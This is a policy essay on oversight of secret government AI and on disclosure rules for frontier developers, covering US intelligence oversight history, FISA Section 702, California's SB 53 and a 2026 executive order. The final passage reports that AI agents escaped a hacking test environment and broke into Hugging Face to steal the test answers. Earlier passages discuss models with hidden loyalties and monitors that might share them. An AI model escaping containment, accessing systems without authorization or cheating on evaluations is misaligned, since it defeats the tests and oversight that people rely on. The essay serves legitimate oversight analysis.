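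This evidence shows that trained officials often keep things secret without good reason, so an agency's assurance that it cannot safely release anything is much less convincing. The evidence does not show what share of secrets about AI is unnecessary.

### Hidden secrets and opaque machines

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the law professor David Pozen distinguishes shallow secrets, which outsiders know exist, from deep secrets, which they don't suspect exist. The redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's Pentagon contract is a shallow secret, because a senator can see the heading and ask about the text. An AI tool that isn't on any list is a deep secret, so outsiders don't know to ask about it. Pozen says depth is a matter of degree and depends partly on how many people know the secret and who they are. A system known only to the president's staff is therefore a deeper secret than one that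 opposition legislators also know about.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI adds another layer of opacity. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) describes her "double black box" as opaque AI systems inside secretive national security agencies. Even if the FBI released every document the reporter wanted, she might not learn why the tool had ranked one person above another, and the agents using it might not know either.

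Whether official secrecy or the opacity of AI is the greater obstacle to detecting a power grab depends on the plot. If a president's aide asks an AI system to compile files on judges, secrecy is the main obstacle, because the request is incriminating in itself and nobody needs to understand the model to see that. If the system has a secret loyalty, opacity is the greater problem, because the government may not know that its own system is compromised. Releasing the contract would not reveal the loyalty, but secrecy would still make it harder to find by limiting how many experts could test the model.

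### What agencies could safely release

There are good reasons to keep much of this information secret. A terrorist who knew the tool's data sources could leave his phone at home, and one who knew how it ranked people could flood it with false posts. Even a tool's existence can be sensitive, because targets would stop using a supposedly secure app if they learned that an agency could read its messages. Officials also need confidentiality to discuss their legal doubts frankly. Secrecy can even protect against a coup, by keeping plans for securing military systems from the plotters.

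These reasons are much weaker for four basic facts about each system.

| Fact | How it would help outsiders | What an adversary might gain | A safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | They could ask questions and request records | Usually little, but a lot if the capability is unexpected | A general description |
| Legal basis | They could dispute the government's reading of the law | Very little | The statute and the main legal conclusion |
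| Scale | They could notice a sudden expansion | A rough idea of capacity | A yearly range |
| Responsible official | Legislators would know whom to question | A target for threats or recruitment | A job title |

The government already publishes its total intelligence budget and the yearly number of foreign targets under its best-known warrantless surveillance programme, and both the agencies and the programme have kept working. Under OMB's guidance, an agency that waives a safety requirement for an AI use it keeps off the public list must still include that use in its published count of waivers. If a tool's existence is truly sensitive, an agency could likewise include it in a published count and describe it only to congressional committees.

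If the FBI published a range for the number of people its tool assesses, the public would see a jump from 500 to 500,000 just before an election. But a plotter might want files on only 600 legislators and judges, who would be easy to miss in a total of 50,000. A separate count of searches on politicians, judges and journalists would be more useful. The FBI already handles investigations of politicians and the news media as a special category, so it could probably produce much of this count. It could publish the count after a delay to avoid alerting a corrupt official under investigation.

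A plotter could leave a system off the list, but an analyst who discovered the system could then report it simply because it was unlisted, without having to decide whether the surveillance itself was legal.

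## What intelligence oversight teaches about checking secret government AI

An analyst who finds an unlisted AI system needs to report it to someone cleared to see secrets. Over the past fifty years, the United States has set up several bodies with such clearance to oversee its intelligence agencies, whose work also can't be fully public. Their record is the closest evidence available on whether a few overseers working in confidence could restrain secret government AI.

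### Who oversees American intelligence

The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee. By law, the executive must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Both parties have members on each committee, so some of the president's opponents should always know what the agencies are doing.

In extraordinary circumstances, the president can shrink this audience for a covert action to eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Administrations have used similar limits for other secret programmes. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few legislators who knew about a warrantless wiretapping programme, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not free to consult his staff. He kept a sealed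 copy of the letter in the committee's secure rooms. A senator briefed alone on a classified AI system would have much the same difficulty evaluating it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court supervises spying under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must generally show probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent, and the judges normally hear only the government's side. The judges rejected about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012. This count understates the court's scrutiny because the court also sends applications back. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that about a quarter of recent applications had changed substantially before approval.

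Agencies also have inspectors general, internal watchdogs who audit their work and take complaints from their staff. The CIA director can cite national security to block an investigation by the agency's inspector general, but must then explain the decision to the committees.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the newest of these bodies. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes it as an "independent, nonpartisan board of experts" that analyses and reports on the executive's counterterrorism work. An AI system for ordinary policing or military command would probably fall outside its remit.

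### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for legislators to watch an agency. In a "police patrol", legislators routinely inspect the agency's work for problems. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and respond when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress relies mostly on alarms and has good reasons to, since the people an agency harms will usually do the work of finding the harm themselves.

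This works badly for secret programmes, because the people they affect don't know they have anything to complain about. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Either someone inside the agency has to raise the alarm, or the overseers have to patrol. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* discusses where inspectors general fit into this distinction. They do some of both, which makes them unusually valuable here and a natural target for a leader with something to hide.

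### How six secret programmes came out

In 1971 burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed them to journalists and members of Congress. The files led to the exposure of COINTELPRO, a campaign the FBI had run since 1956 to disrupt political groups. In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had been spying on the anti-war movement. The agency had opened files on about 7,200 Americans under Operation CHAOS.

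The Senate responded by creating a special investigative committee, known as the Church Committee after its chairman, Frank Church. Its staff documented these programmes in detail and uncovered much of another, SHAMROCK, in which telegraph companies had been giving the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since 1945. This work led to the permanent intelligence committees and FISA.

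| Programme | Time before exposure | Who exposed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO (FBI) | 15 years | Burglars and journalists | The FBI ended it, and the Justice Department later wrote rules for domestic investigations |
| Operation CHAOS (CIA) | 7 years | The New York Times | Congress created permanent intelligence committees |
| SHAMROCK (NSA) | 30 years | Congressional investigators and journalists | Congress passed FISA |
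| Warrantless wiretapping (NSA) | 4 years | The New York Times, in 2005 | The surveillance court took over supervision, and a 2008 law permitted much of the collection |
| Bulk phone records (NSA) | 12 years | Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, in 2013 | Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 |
| Secret detention (CIA) | 3 years for the prisons, 12 for a detailed official account | The Washington Post, then the Senate intelligence committee | President Obama closed the prisons in 2009, and Congress restricted interrogation methods in 2015 |

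The permanent overseers were not the first to expose any of the six cases. Congressional investigators helped expose SHAMROCK, but they worked for a temporary committee that the Senate created in response to press reports. The dates also slightly overstate Snowden's role, because USA Today had already reported in 2006 that the NSA had a huge database of phone records. Snowden supplied the proof, a secret court order.

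Ignorance explains the first three cases fairly well, since the main confidential bodies did not yet exist, but it does not explain the last three. The White House briefed a handful of congressional leaders and the surveillance court's presiding judge on the wiretapping. The same court had been approving the phone records programme since 2006. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining what he meant. On CIA detention, the full committees heard about the interrogation methods only in September 2006, on the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme.

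Counting scandals understates what overseers achieve, however, because problems they fix quietly don't become scandals. In 2009 the Justice Department told the surveillance court that the NSA had been checking phone records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton temporarily required the agency to get the court's approval for individual searches. The public learned of this more than four years later.

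Routine audits have also found abuses that then became public. Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to review the FBI's demands for customer records, and in 2007 he reported widespread misuse. Justice Department reviewers later discovered that an FBI analyst had searched foreign intelligence data for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Such a search could help an incumbent against his opponents, and the reviewers could find it because the system logged searches.

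Confidential access seems most useful once a programme is known to exist. The Senate's study of CIA detention, which no journalist could have carried out, drew on more than six million pages of the agency's records and concluded that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about the detention programme's results. After Snowden's disclosures, the privacy board read the classified files on the phone records programme. It concluded that the law did not authorise the programme, and found no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference.

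An agency can also interfere with its overseers, as the CIA did during the Senate study. Committee staff read the documents at a CIA facility, on computers the agency provided. The CIA's inspector general confirmed in 2014 that agency employees had improperly searched the part of the network reserved for the committee. Inspectors of a classified AI system should therefore have their own computers and not rely on an AI assistant supplied by the agency they are inspecting.

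### The overseers since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were illegal. She declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

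He also dismissed three Democrats from the privacy board, leaving too few members for a quorum. Two of them sued, and Walton, now hearing the case as an ordinary federal judge, declared their dismissals void (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). Six weeks later, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended his ruling (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025), and the full court declined to reconsider that decision (MLex, *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings*, 2025). The court then put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision on a similar dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

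The U.S. Supreme Court issued that decision, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in June and sided with the president. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* summarises it as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court in November to protect the board. The dismissed members seem unlikely to win, because the law that created the board never expressly limited the president's power to remove them. Any new AI watchdog inside the executive branch would have the same weakness.

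One of the main surveillance powers, Section 702 of FISA, also lapsed on 12 June 2026. It let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target, and in the process they also collected those foreigners' messages with Americans. The program had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The fight that preceded the lapse was only partly about privacy. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to extend the power while Bill Pulte was set to become acting director of national intelligence, and that Trump wanted any extension tied to an election bill.

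The collection continued. The surveillance court had approved another year of it in March, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that this approval lasts until March 2027 whatever Congress does. In April, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, one from each party, asked the government to publish the court's order within 15 days, but it had not done so by December. If two of the country's best-placed overseers cannot get a court order published, they would probably struggle to make an AI contract public.

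In another letter, which the Congressional Research Service describes, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap left when Congress let the power expire. Their worry is understandable, because Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily briefing by the government's count, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. But their request shows how overseers can come to depend on what they oversee, and they might be similarly indulgent towards a government that relied on AI for most of its intelligence work.

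By mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, wanted to settle the matter before the new Congress sits, because the version passed next year would be "very different". He wanted this even though his party had just done well in the midterm elections. Opposition control of a committee should improve oversight, but some senior opposition members may share the agencies' priorities.

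Expiry dates at least force agencies to justify themselves. When Congress last extended the power, in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' messages into law. The bureau reported 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. These totals don't show how many searches were improper, but similar figures for government AI would be very useful to overseers.

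### Extending the model to AI

Forethought's 2026 post proposes several ways to adapt this system to government AI. It suggests putting some of them into the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. But Congress can also use these bills to extend secret powers with little debate, as the fight over Section 702 shows.

If the logs of government AI were federal records, officials could not lawfully delete them at will. That would help a later investigation, but it would not physically prevent deletion. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations despite objections from White House lawyers, and prosecutors later declined to bring charges over it. A copy of each log should therefore go promptly to an archive that the agency cannot alter, encrypted if necessary.

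The president's office is a separate problem, because the records of his close advisers come under the Presidential Records Act. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the White House has tried to do away with this law, and that appeals judges pressed its lawyer hard on whether the president's authority over his documents has any limit. If the White House wins, logs of a presidential aide's use of an AI model could be unprotected, even if logs of the FBI's use of the same model are safe.

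**Automatic flagging.** If the law guaranteed that software's reports of suspicious activity went directly to a court or committee, a president could not limit the audience to eight people as easily as he can with a briefing. But false alarms would be a practical problem. Suppose government AI handles ten million requests a month, 100 of them abusive. A filter that caught 90% of the abuses and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other requests would send the committee 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones each month, more than most committees have the staff to read.

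A narrower rule, such as flagging any bulk search that included legislators, judges or political donors, would produce far fewer reports and would still have caught the search on campaign donors. The surveillance court seems a worse place to send those reports than a committee, because its judges mostly rule on what the government brings them and have no investigators of their own. They could still be useful for confirming that an emergency search had a legal basis.

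**More audits by the GAO.** Forethought wants the GAO, Congress's auditor, to have more capacity to examine AI in national security work. This may be the most robust of the proposals, since the GAO belongs to the legislative branch and the president cannot dismiss its head. The GAO can also look for problems without waiting for a complaint. Its main weakness is limited access. The Justice Department advised in 1988 that the GAO had no authority to review intelligence activities. Congress ordered new rules on access in 2010, but they still let agencies withhold a good deal of information. More auditors would achieve little without a right of access to the logs, the model and the people who run it.

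**Safe routes for whistleblowers.** An intelligence employee with an urgent concern normally takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The employee can contact the committees directly only after telling the agency's leaders and following their instructions for doing so securely. This would alert the leaders even if the complaint were about them.

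In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on legal advice. The inspector general told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed anyway, and the House went on to impeach the president. This is probably the best modern example of a confidential channel exposing a president's conduct. It worked only because the inspector general was willing to go around his superior, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following spring.

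Forethought's proposal to let national security whistleblowers talk to Congress would remove that dependence on a single official. The protection should also cover AI suppliers' cleared engineers, some of whom may work alongside military users. FISA also lets a communications company challenge a secret surveillance order before the surveillance court, a feature worth copying that Forethought does not mention. A similar right would let an AI supplier contest a classified request without obeying it or breaking secrecy law.

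The people who receive this information also need help understanding it. Forethought recommends technical fellowships, AI tools for legislators and judges, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress scientific advice until the office closed in 1995. A security-cleared specialist from such an office might have enabled Rockefeller to form a view of the wiretapping programme.

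### Where AI is easier and harder to oversee than people

Forethought points out that AI systems could read the reasoning and other records left by government AI and flag suspicious behaviour. This would change the cost of patrols, which McCubbins and Schwartz gave as one reason Congress relied on complaints. Software could check every request an agency made, rather than only the sample that human auditors can check.

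Inspectors can also repeat an AI system's decision. If they have the same model and the original request, they can replace the name of an opposition senator with that of the president's ally and see whether the answer changes. They can't rerun a meeting between officials, and the officials may lie about what they said. The system's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may not reflect what produced the answer. Software used to review the system could share a secret loyalty with it, so it should come from a different developer than the system did.

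An agency using AI could start and finish an operation in the time an oversight committee takes to schedule a briefing. Forethought also argues that the friction of a large bureaucracy has always limited what a leader can impose on a country, and that AI could remove that friction.

The loss of human witnesses is a greater problem, because most of the programmes in the table became public through people who knew about them. Operation CHAOS had around 50 staff at its peak, largely to collect and index information, which AI does well. As a rough illustration, if each of 50 employees had a 0.2% chance per year of going to a journalist or a legislator, the chance that at least one did so within seven years would be about 50%. With three employees, the chance over the same period would be about 4%.

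Congress could partly replace those witnesses by requiring several people from different offices to approve sensitive uses of AI, such as searches on legislators or deployments of armed robots inside the country. Forethought suggests a similar rule for autonomous weapons, mainly so that no single commander could turn them on domestic opponents. Requiring several approvals would also mean that several people knew what had been ordered, and each of them would need a direct way to report to Congress.

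## Public disclosure or disclosure to the government alone

Under most existing rules on reporting internal AI use, the sensitive material goes to a government office and not to the public. This gives thieves and foreign spies less information to exploit and lets companies write more frankly. A developer might tell a regulator that its unreleased model can break into a particular bank's network, but it would be very unlikely to publish that.

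Disclosure to the executive alone can leave a country worse protected than no disclosure if the person planning a power grab runs the government. Suppose a president learns from a confidential report that an unreleased model can take control of the army's drones. He now knows about a weapon that his opponents don't know about, and which company to press for it. Without the report, he wouldn't have known about it either.

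If the plotter is instead a company's chief executive, the executive branch is a good recipient because it has inspectors and prosecutors. Legislators writing a disclosure rule can't know which kind of plotter they will face, so they need recipients that neither kind controls.

### Who could receive the information

| Recipient | What it could safely receive | What it can do | Who can silence it |
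|---|---|---|---|
| The public | General capability levels and limits on use | Vote, protest, boycott, prepare defences | Nobody, once the information is out |
| The legislature | Nearly everything, through cleared members of both parties | Subpoena, cut funding, legislate, impeach | Its own majority, and secrecy rules |
| Courts | Whatever a case requires, under seal | Order officials or companies to stop | The government, through the state secrets privilege |
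| State governments | Companies' internal records, but few military secrets | Investigate and sue companies | Congress, by overriding state law |
| Independent evaluators | Full technical detail | Test claims and explain them | The company that grants access, or the government through classification |
| Allied governments | Capability levels and vulnerabilities | Test models, secure their own systems, raise the alarm | The US executive, by cutting off access |
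| Rival firms | Vulnerabilities in shared systems | Judge whether a claim is plausible, fix weaknesses | The government, as a major customer |

Opposition legislators probably have the best combination of access to secret information and legal protection for revealing it. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court later held that this protection covered him. Few members have done the same, partly because their chamber can still punish them and agencies may stop sharing secrets with them.

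Judges are harder for a president to remove, but they can't act until somebody brings a case. Rival firms understand the technology better than any other recipient, but they also have the most to gain commercially from a company's secrets. It therefore makes sense to tell them only about weaknesses they can help fix.

Allied governments could warn the world about a capability that a president wanted to hide, and a US prosecutor would have little power over them. But they depend on American companies for access to the models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes how the administration used export controls on 12 June 2026 to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, the company had to withdraw the model from everyone. A similar order could cut off an ally's testers overnight.

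### California's confidential summaries

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that made California's SB 53 a public disclosure bill (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Lawmakers then narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September. One change replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Others dropped the independent audits planned from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

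In the law's final section, according to AGORA's copy, the Legislature justifies the secrecy by finding that publishing these assessments could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with. This is a good reason to withhold the details of an unfixed vulnerability, but a poor one for withholding how many people can use a model or whether a company has filed anything.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected even to the confidential version. They thought quarterly reports were unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from the state. They cited a passage from the governor's expert working group in support. But the group wrote in that passage that companies could publish general details about risks "without undermining security", and asked for care only with specific vulnerabilities. This comes closer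 to supporting a public summary with a confidential annex.

A journalist could not obtain the internal-use summaries through a public records request, because they are exempt. The law may also keep them from other officials. It lets the emergency office and the attorney general pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not list the summaries among them. A legislator could argue that nothing forbids the office from sharing the summaries, and the office could reply that its duty to restrict access forbids it.

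California does not appear to have published anything from the summaries in the law's first eleven months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a portal for companies to submit them but doesn't show how many have arrived or from whom. The office's annual reports, which begin in January 2027, need to cover only safety incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form. A list of which companies had filed, and when, would reveal nothing useful to a thief and would at least show whether the system was running.

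Under another clause, which matters more for a power grab, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to tell anyone how it used a model, the company could argue that it no longer had to tell California. The contract might also be secret, which would make it hard for the state to check that claim.

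California may soon ask more of AI developers. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to order shutdowns. It also promises "transparency into automated AI R&D" but doesn't make clear whether the public would see the results. The emergency office is gaining expertise, since someone who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long guide to implementing SB 53, now works there.

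### The executive order of June 2026

In his order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

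The government selects these partners, while developers still decide when to release a model to the public, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reported.

A sound reason for early access is that officials who know what a new model can do have time to repair government networks and help banks and hospitals repair theirs. The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies and companies can deal with security flaws together.

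But the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to use the models it assesses for hacking ability. If the access lets officials use models as well as test them, the executive gets a regular head start. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a rejected draft allowed up to 90 days of early access and that some industry officials wanted 14. If a company finished a new model every 90 days, a 30-day head start would put the executive ahead of its chosen partners a third of the time, while the 90 days in the rejected draft would have kept it ahead all the time.

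Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration imposed the export controls on Fable 5. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime, set up abruptly and without due process for the company. He leaves open whether the underlying security concern was justified. Either way, other developers have reason to wonder how voluntary their cooperation is.

The administration was negotiating voluntary standards with the companies by early July (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). It finalised the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups called for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read the rules were the large ones, and that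 most open-source developers had not seen them.

The framework was still secret on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would exclude allied governments, one of the few recipients outside the president's reach.

Nothing suggests that officials have misused their early access, but outsiders can't check because they don't know the rules or the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept high-stakes AI just because they trust institutions. Publishing the framework and a yearly count of the models tested would be a modest start, and neither would reveal how models break into computer systems.

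### Federal preemption and Anthropic's draft bill

States are useful recipients of disclosures because the president cannot dismiss a governor or a state attorney general. However, Congress can take this role away from states by preempting state law, or replacing it with federal law.

Bullock makes a good case for federal regulation. The federal government has far more money and expertise, and can write detailed rules that no state could. California could do little about xAI, which complied with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general framework. He would accept losing the state laws in return for equally strong federal ones, but he opposed the June discussion draft of the federal bill because its preemption went much further.

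Disclosure to the government alone would be a reasonable trade-off for accidents but is a bad one for power grabs, because competent officials are not necessarily independent of the president. Bullock himself notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns, and a president planning to misuse AI could appoint someone far more willing to go along.

According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive the federal reports, but they could no longer demand anything the federal rules left out.

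Anthropic has been circulating a rival bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk, and no other agency or official could suspend one. The bill would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

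Critics objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the court would not have to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Evaluators could also certify themselves, and Bullock expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

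Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch". Given the Pentagon's blacklisting and the export controls, Anthropic's caution about handing the executive more power is easy to understand. A president who can block any model at will can demand favours from every developer. The critics worry more about a government that cannot act in time, and they are probably right when a model is about to escape or help build a weapon.

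Neither side's main argument settles who should be informed. Anthropic's draft limits the Commerce Department's enforcement power, but relies on the department to receive the most urgent warnings and removes the states' own reporting systems. Congress could keep the court's role and require that the evaluators' warnings also go to legislators and state attorneys general. Anthropic has said that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite it.

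### Avoiding a single recipient

**Simultaneous filing.** A company or evaluator could send the same report to several branches of government at once, so that no recipient could withhold it from the others. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each reader has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking, one office with five readers has about a 2.5% chance of a leak, and five such offices have about 12%. That risk is tolerable for a capability level, but not for working instructions on how to break into a power station, which few of these recipients need.

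Each recipient may also assume that another will act. A rule could reduce this risk by giving each recipient a specific task. For example, it could require a committee to hold a closed hearing within 30 days.

One option is a public summary with a confidential annex, and SB 53 already contains part of this design. When a company redacts a document it has to publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Because the company writes both versions, someone who has read the annex needs to confirm that the summary is fair. California could treat the internal-use summaries the same way.

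Under SB 53, the internal-use summaries stay secret unless the law changes. A rule could instead require each report to be published after a year unless a judge extended the delay. Officials would then have to defend secrecy in court, rather than keep it by doing nothing. Reports published after a year would come too late to expose most plots in progress, but an official who expected to still be in office when a report came out would have a reason to avoid misconduct.

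If evaluators are free to say that something is missing, readers can ask for it. METR had this freedom with Anthropic and told readers that the company had removed most of the strongest evidence. The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked for the full text. He might not have known to ask if METR had published a summary with no visible gaps.

A government can forbid an evaluator from mentioning a secret. Some internet companies have dealt with similar bans by regularly stating that they have received no secret orders, and dropping the statement when it stops being true. Reddit's statement disappeared from its transparency report in 2016. An evaluator could likewise certify each quarter that nobody had restricted its report, though it is unclear whether courts would protect its right to stop certifying this.

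### An executive that wants silence

Suppose Congress combines these designs. Every quarter, an independent evaluator tests each developer's unreleased models. It sends its report on the same day to the Commerce Department, the leaders of both parties on one committee in each chamber, and the attorneys general of two states governed by different parties. A one-page summary becomes public after 30 days, and the full report after a year unless a judge delays it.

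In March the evaluator finds that a company's new model can take control of most of the army's drones. The president wants to keep this secret until he can use it.

The president would achieve little by telling the Commerce Department to suppress the report, because four legislators and two attorneys general also have it. He could threaten the company's contracts, but the company doesn't control the report. He might then try to classify it, but the classification rules generally don't cover a private evaluator's test of a private model.

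He would have a much stronger claim if the evaluator had used the NSA's classified benchmark, because the scores would then be classified too. The rule should therefore require evaluators to run their own unclassified tests and file the results before any government testing begins.

The president could also ask a court to stop the public summary. In 1971 the government won an order stopping the New York Times from publishing more of the Pentagon Papers for about two weeks, until the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers. A similar delay would waste valuable time. But the lawsuit itself would show that the president was trying to hide something, and the committee leaders could meanwhile start the defensive work by asking the army in a closed hearing what it had done to secure its drones.

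He would do better to act before March. If the Commerce Department licensed evaluators, he could have it revoke this evaluator's licence. Congress could guard against this by also accepting state-approved evaluators, and California has just passed a law creating a framework for them. He could also write a secrecy clause into the company's next contract. To prevent that, the rule would have to override federal contracts, unlike SB 53, which gives way to them. Or he could ask a friendly majority in Congress to repeal the rule, which would be hard to prevent but would have to happen publicly.

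Disclosing to several recipients who answer to different people is useful even if each of them usually gives in to pressure. As an invented example, suppose the president can always silence the Commerce Department and has a 70% chance of silencing each of four other recipients: the opposition's committee leaders, the two attorneys general and the evaluator. If these chances are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the four speaks out. That chance falls to 66% if one court order would silence both attorneys general together, and to zero if the Commerce Department is the only recipient.

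The design is much weaker for AI that already runs on classified networks. The government controls those systems and the records they produce, so it can lawfully keep them from state officials, most evaluators and the public. Only cleared legislators and their auditors could then examine them, along with judges if somebody can bring a case. An ambitious president would therefore have good reason to move the most useful models onto classified networks early, so a rule should require developers to file their reports before they hand a model over.

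## How disclosure duties can be evaded

A company can evade a duty to report more easily than a president can suppress the report, because the president has to deal with the people who already have it. Many of the company's options are legal. Its lawyers can decide that the duty doesn't apply, or it can file a report that is accurate but useless.

New York City's rules on hiring software show how common the first option can be. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

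The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion and lets employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that has posted nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which. An employer whose audit went badly also has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, because a rejected applicant could use the published figures in a lawsuit.

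The city's checks were weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years, probably in part because applicants rarely know that software helped reject them.

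The remedy is to make companies file even when they think they are exempt, so that failing to file would clearly be a violation. Any company with more than a set amount of computing power could have to send a signed statement each quarter, even if it only explains why the company has no model to report.

### Definitions, thresholds and timing

Narrow definitions left a similar gap in California in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one unreleased, when agents built on them escaped the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but an official from the state's emergency office told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

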